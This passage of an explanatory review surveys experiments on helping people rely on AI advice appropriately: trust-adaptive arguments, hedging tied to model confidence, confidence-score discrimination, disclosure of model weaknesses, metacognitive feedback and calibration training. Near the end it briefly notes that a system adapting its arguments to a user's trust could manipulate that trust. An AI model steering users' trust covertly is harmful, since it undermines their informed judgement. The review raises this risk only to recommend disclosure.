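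The experiment also shows why a survey of trust can't replace a measure of behaviour. People reported less trust after the advice got worse. When the advice improved, their performance with it recovered, but their reported trust didn't.

### Help that adapts to the user's trust

A measure that encourages people to rely on AI more at some times and less at others could avoid lowering reliance across the board. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, tried this with doctors making diagnoses and with other people answering school science questions. On each of 30 problems, participants answered alone, saw an AI system's answer and confidence, and answered again. They then learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

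Without any special help, people's trust in the AI affected how they treated its next answer. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% otherwise.

The researchers therefore showed people a short argument for the AI's answer when their trust was 4 or lower, and reasons the answer might be wrong when it was 9 or 10. They measured inappropriate reliance by adding the rates of overreliance and underreliance. The supporting arguments reduced this total by 9% to 38% when trust was low, and the opposing ones reduced it by 19% to 36% when trust was high. The reductions across all problems were smaller, because most people got no extra help when their trust was in between.

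The timing of an intervention mattered as much as its content. People who saw supporting arguments on every problem did not improve as much, and the doctors among them made less accurate decisions. Making people wait ten seconds before the final answer reduced overreliance when trust was high, even though they received no new information. A message that the AI was "thinking" did not help when trust was low.

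The approach also worked with a real language model, Llama 3.1 8B. When their trust was low or high, people with adapted help got 68% of the disputed questions right, compared with 58% for people without it. These are some of the best results for any measure, but they come from groups of only 20 to 30 people, who all learned the right answer after every problem.

The bigger obstacle is that the system needs a measure of how much the user trusts it. The participants reported their trust 30 times, which few people would do at work. Srinivasan and Thomason tried five ways to estimate trust from the history of right and wrong answers, and all were poor at detecting low or high trust. High trust may also be justified if the AI is far more accurate than the user, and an argument against its answer could then do harm.

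A user could apply the same idea without special software by asking for the best case against an answer they are about to accept and the best case for one they are about to dismiss. This is a reasonable habit, but the experiments didn't test it. People who decide for themselves when to ask for opposing arguments might do so mainly when they already have doubts.

### Signals that vary with the answer

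An expression of doubt can help people tell which answers are wrong if the model uses it more often when it is wrong, unlike a standard warning attached to every answer. In an early test, *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Sunnie Kim and colleagues asked 404 people to answer medical questions, some of them using a fictional AI search engine. When the AI expressed doubt in the first person, people agreed with it less and got more questions right, apparently because they followed fewer wrong answers. Impersonal wording, such as "It's not clear, but...", had weaker effects that could have been due to chance.

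Later work clarified which hedges are useful. Readers became better at telling right answers from wrong ones when researchers matched the wording to the model's internal confidence, as described earlier. The opposing arguments in Srinivasan and Thomason's experiments also included many hedges, but each came with a reason, such as another diagnosis that fitted the symptoms. A buyer comparing two chatbots should therefore prefer the one that hedges more often on its wrong answers, even if the other hedges more often overall.

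In *Beyond Accuracy*, Li and Steyvers tested how much a better confidence signal helps. They asked 110 people to pick the most common of four colours in a moving cloud of dots, 100 times each. Participants first answered alone, then saw an AI's answer and confidence and could change their own answer. They were told the correct answer each time. The AI's discrimination (how well its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, measured by AUROC) varied between groups.

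| AI's accuracy | AI's AUROC | People's accuracy alone | People's accuracy with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 67% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 69% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 73% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 78% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% |

People given useless confidence scores did about as well as if they had accepted every answer. They were right 78% of the time with nearly perfect scores, even when the AI was right only 55% of the time. This is strong evidence that people do better when confidence scores distinguish right answers from wrong ones, because the researchers assigned the AI systems at random and kept accuracy the same in the first four groups.

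Current products probably won't produce gains this large. The language models discussed earlier had AUROCs of roughly 0.7 to 0.8 on several sets of questions, closest to the second row, where people's final accuracy was only two points higher than with useless scores.

Developers can also tell people about a model's weaknesses before they use it. Ventura and colleagues tested this in an experiment on skin lesions, with modest results. One group saw examples showing that rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the AI's prediction, even though the lesion was the same. A comparison group saw none.

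This disclosure affected how people rated individual predictions, but not their score on a general questionnaire about trust. It significantly changed the gap between people's trust ratings and the AI's actual performance on three of six benchmarks, and the gap between their accuracy estimates and its actual performance on four. Ventura and colleagues describe the differences as inconsistent and say their prediction was only partly confirmed. Showing examples of confident or unconfident predictions without the warning about altered images had little effect.

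People's ratings also didn't become better calibrated over the 15 cases. That is unsurprising if they weren't told the correct diagnoses, since people learn little about a model's reliability without finding out whether its answers were right. The study measured ratings, not decisions, so it doesn't show whether disclosure helps people reject wrong predictions. Developers should still disclose known weaknesses, because users can't avoid problems they don't know about. A warning like "Don't rely on the result if the photo is blurred" is probably more useful than "this system can make mistakes", because it tells people when to be careful.

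### Feedback on how people use a model

Training may aim to make people less dependent on a model or better at judging its answers. *Designing Against Deskilling* shows that a measure can reduce dependence without measurably improving people's judgement of their own work. Participants practised ten fraction problems, most of them with an AI assistant that gave the full answer only on request. They then took a six-question test without AI.

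After each problem, some participants saw a short note describing how they had used the assistant, what that meant for their practice and what they might notice next time. Psychologists call this metacognitive feedback. Other participants earned more points for asking for less help, and some received both the notes and this incentive.

| Group | Problems on which people asked for the full answer | Test score without AI |
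|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 65% |
| AI only | 18% | 62% |
| AI with feedback | 13% | 67% |
| AI with points for using less help | 15% | 58% |
| AI with both | 10% | 64% |

The notes reduced requests for full answers and raised test scores by about five percentage points, although the 95% confidence interval for the scores just includes zero. They worked mainly by making people less likely to request full answers on consecutive problems. About as many people asked for a full answer at least once with the notes as without them, but after asking for one, people asked again on the next problem 56% of the time with the notes and 70% without them. The points made people use the assistant less overall, but didn't significantly reduce requests for full answers or improve test scores.

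The groups did not differ significantly in how accurately they predicted their test scores, or in how well their confidence separated their right answers from their wrong ones (average AUROCs were between 0.70 and 0.76). Both measures covered people's own answers, so the experiment can't show whether the notes help people spot a model's mistakes. An employer who wants staff to keep practising a skill has some reason to try such notes, but shouldn't rely on them to teach staff when to trust AI.

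### Training with scored practice

Practice at judging a model's answers has worked better, at least on the task people practise. In Li and Steyvers' *Learning to Trust* experiment, people who saw the standard confidence scores accepted 72% of right answers and 48% of wrong ones in the first ten of 50 scored trials. In the last ten, they accepted 90% of right answers and 18% of wrong ones. Both rates improved, so this clearly passes the test, but the task stayed the same throughout.

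Calibration about one's own answers is harder to teach. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) notes that past studies failed to improve calibration by telling people whether each answer was right or by scoring their probabilities with rules that reward honesty. Most courses that succeed combine expert teaching with personal feedback, and trainers may need 100 or more answers from each person to measure how miscalibrated that person is.

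The paper describes a method that takes fewer resources. In its experiment, 300 novices estimated the probability that images of white blood cells showed a sign of cancer. They first judged 100 images with feedback, then practised with an AI that was right 94% of the time and showed its prediction after each of theirs. One group saw the AI's original probabilities, which were too cautious given its accuracy. Another saw corrected, well-calibrated probabilities, and a third saw only yes-or-no predictions. All three groups then judged new images without help.

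Only the first group became better calibrated. The typical gap between their stated probabilities and the observed frequencies fell from about 25 percentage points to 20. They didn't clearly improve more than the other groups at telling the two kinds of cell apart. They probably learned mainly to make all their estimates less extreme.

Surprisingly, the worse-calibrated AI taught people better. A well-calibrated system that is right 94% of the time has to give near-certain scores for most images, so those scores look much like answers given without them. The worse-calibrated AI's more cautious scores gave overconfident novices an example of moderation.

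The new images were of the same type as the old ones, so it is unclear whether these gains carry over to new kinds of question. A general shift towards less extreme estimates could also make calibration worse on easy questions, where people are often already underconfident.

The classic test of calibration training is *Training for Calibration* (1980), in which Lichtenstein and Fischhoff gave people up to 11 sessions of 200 questions, with detailed feedback on their calibration after each session. People improved considerably, and almost all of the improvement came after the first round of feedback. It carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others. One long session with a summary of results may therefore achieve most of what a longer course would, but people should practise on the kinds of question they will face at work. Anyone buying such training should ask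 how people did on new questions some weeks later, without feedback, including how often they followed right and wrong model answers.

### What falls to the user and what to the developer

In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers explain that if users can correct for a model's misleading confidence, developers could accept some miscalibration and concentrate on helping people work with the model. Otherwise, developers need to make calibration a priority, perhaps at the expense of accuracy, fairness or computing power.

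The case for leaving more to users is that they can learn to correct for a model's consistent overconfidence, as that experiment showed. They also know things the developer doesn't, such as how much harm an error would do and how the model has performed on their own questions. If a developer sets one level of caution for everyone, the model will be too cautious for some users and not cautious enough for others.

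The argument for giving developers more responsibility is that users are slow to learn how to correct for a model's over- or underconfidence, and most never get the feedback they need to do it. Millions of users would each have to discover a bias that the developer could measure once, then start again when the model changed. And if a model's stated confidence doesn't differ between its right and wrong answers, users can't tell them apart by adjusting it.

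The second argument is stronger for the confidence signal itself, because developers can test the signal on thousands of questions with known answers. They also need to test it on people, since a technically sound signal can confuse its readers, as highlighting did. The confidence they display should depend on what the tool is for. Understated confidence may suit a training exercise, but in a working tool it would lead people to reject correct answers.

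Developers' interests don't always match those of users. A company that fears lawsuits may worry more about overreliance, while one that wants more use may worry more about underreliance. A system that adapts its arguments to the user's trust could manipulate that trust. Srinivasan and Thomason recommend telling users when a system is modelling their trust. Organisations that buy such a system should also run their own trial.
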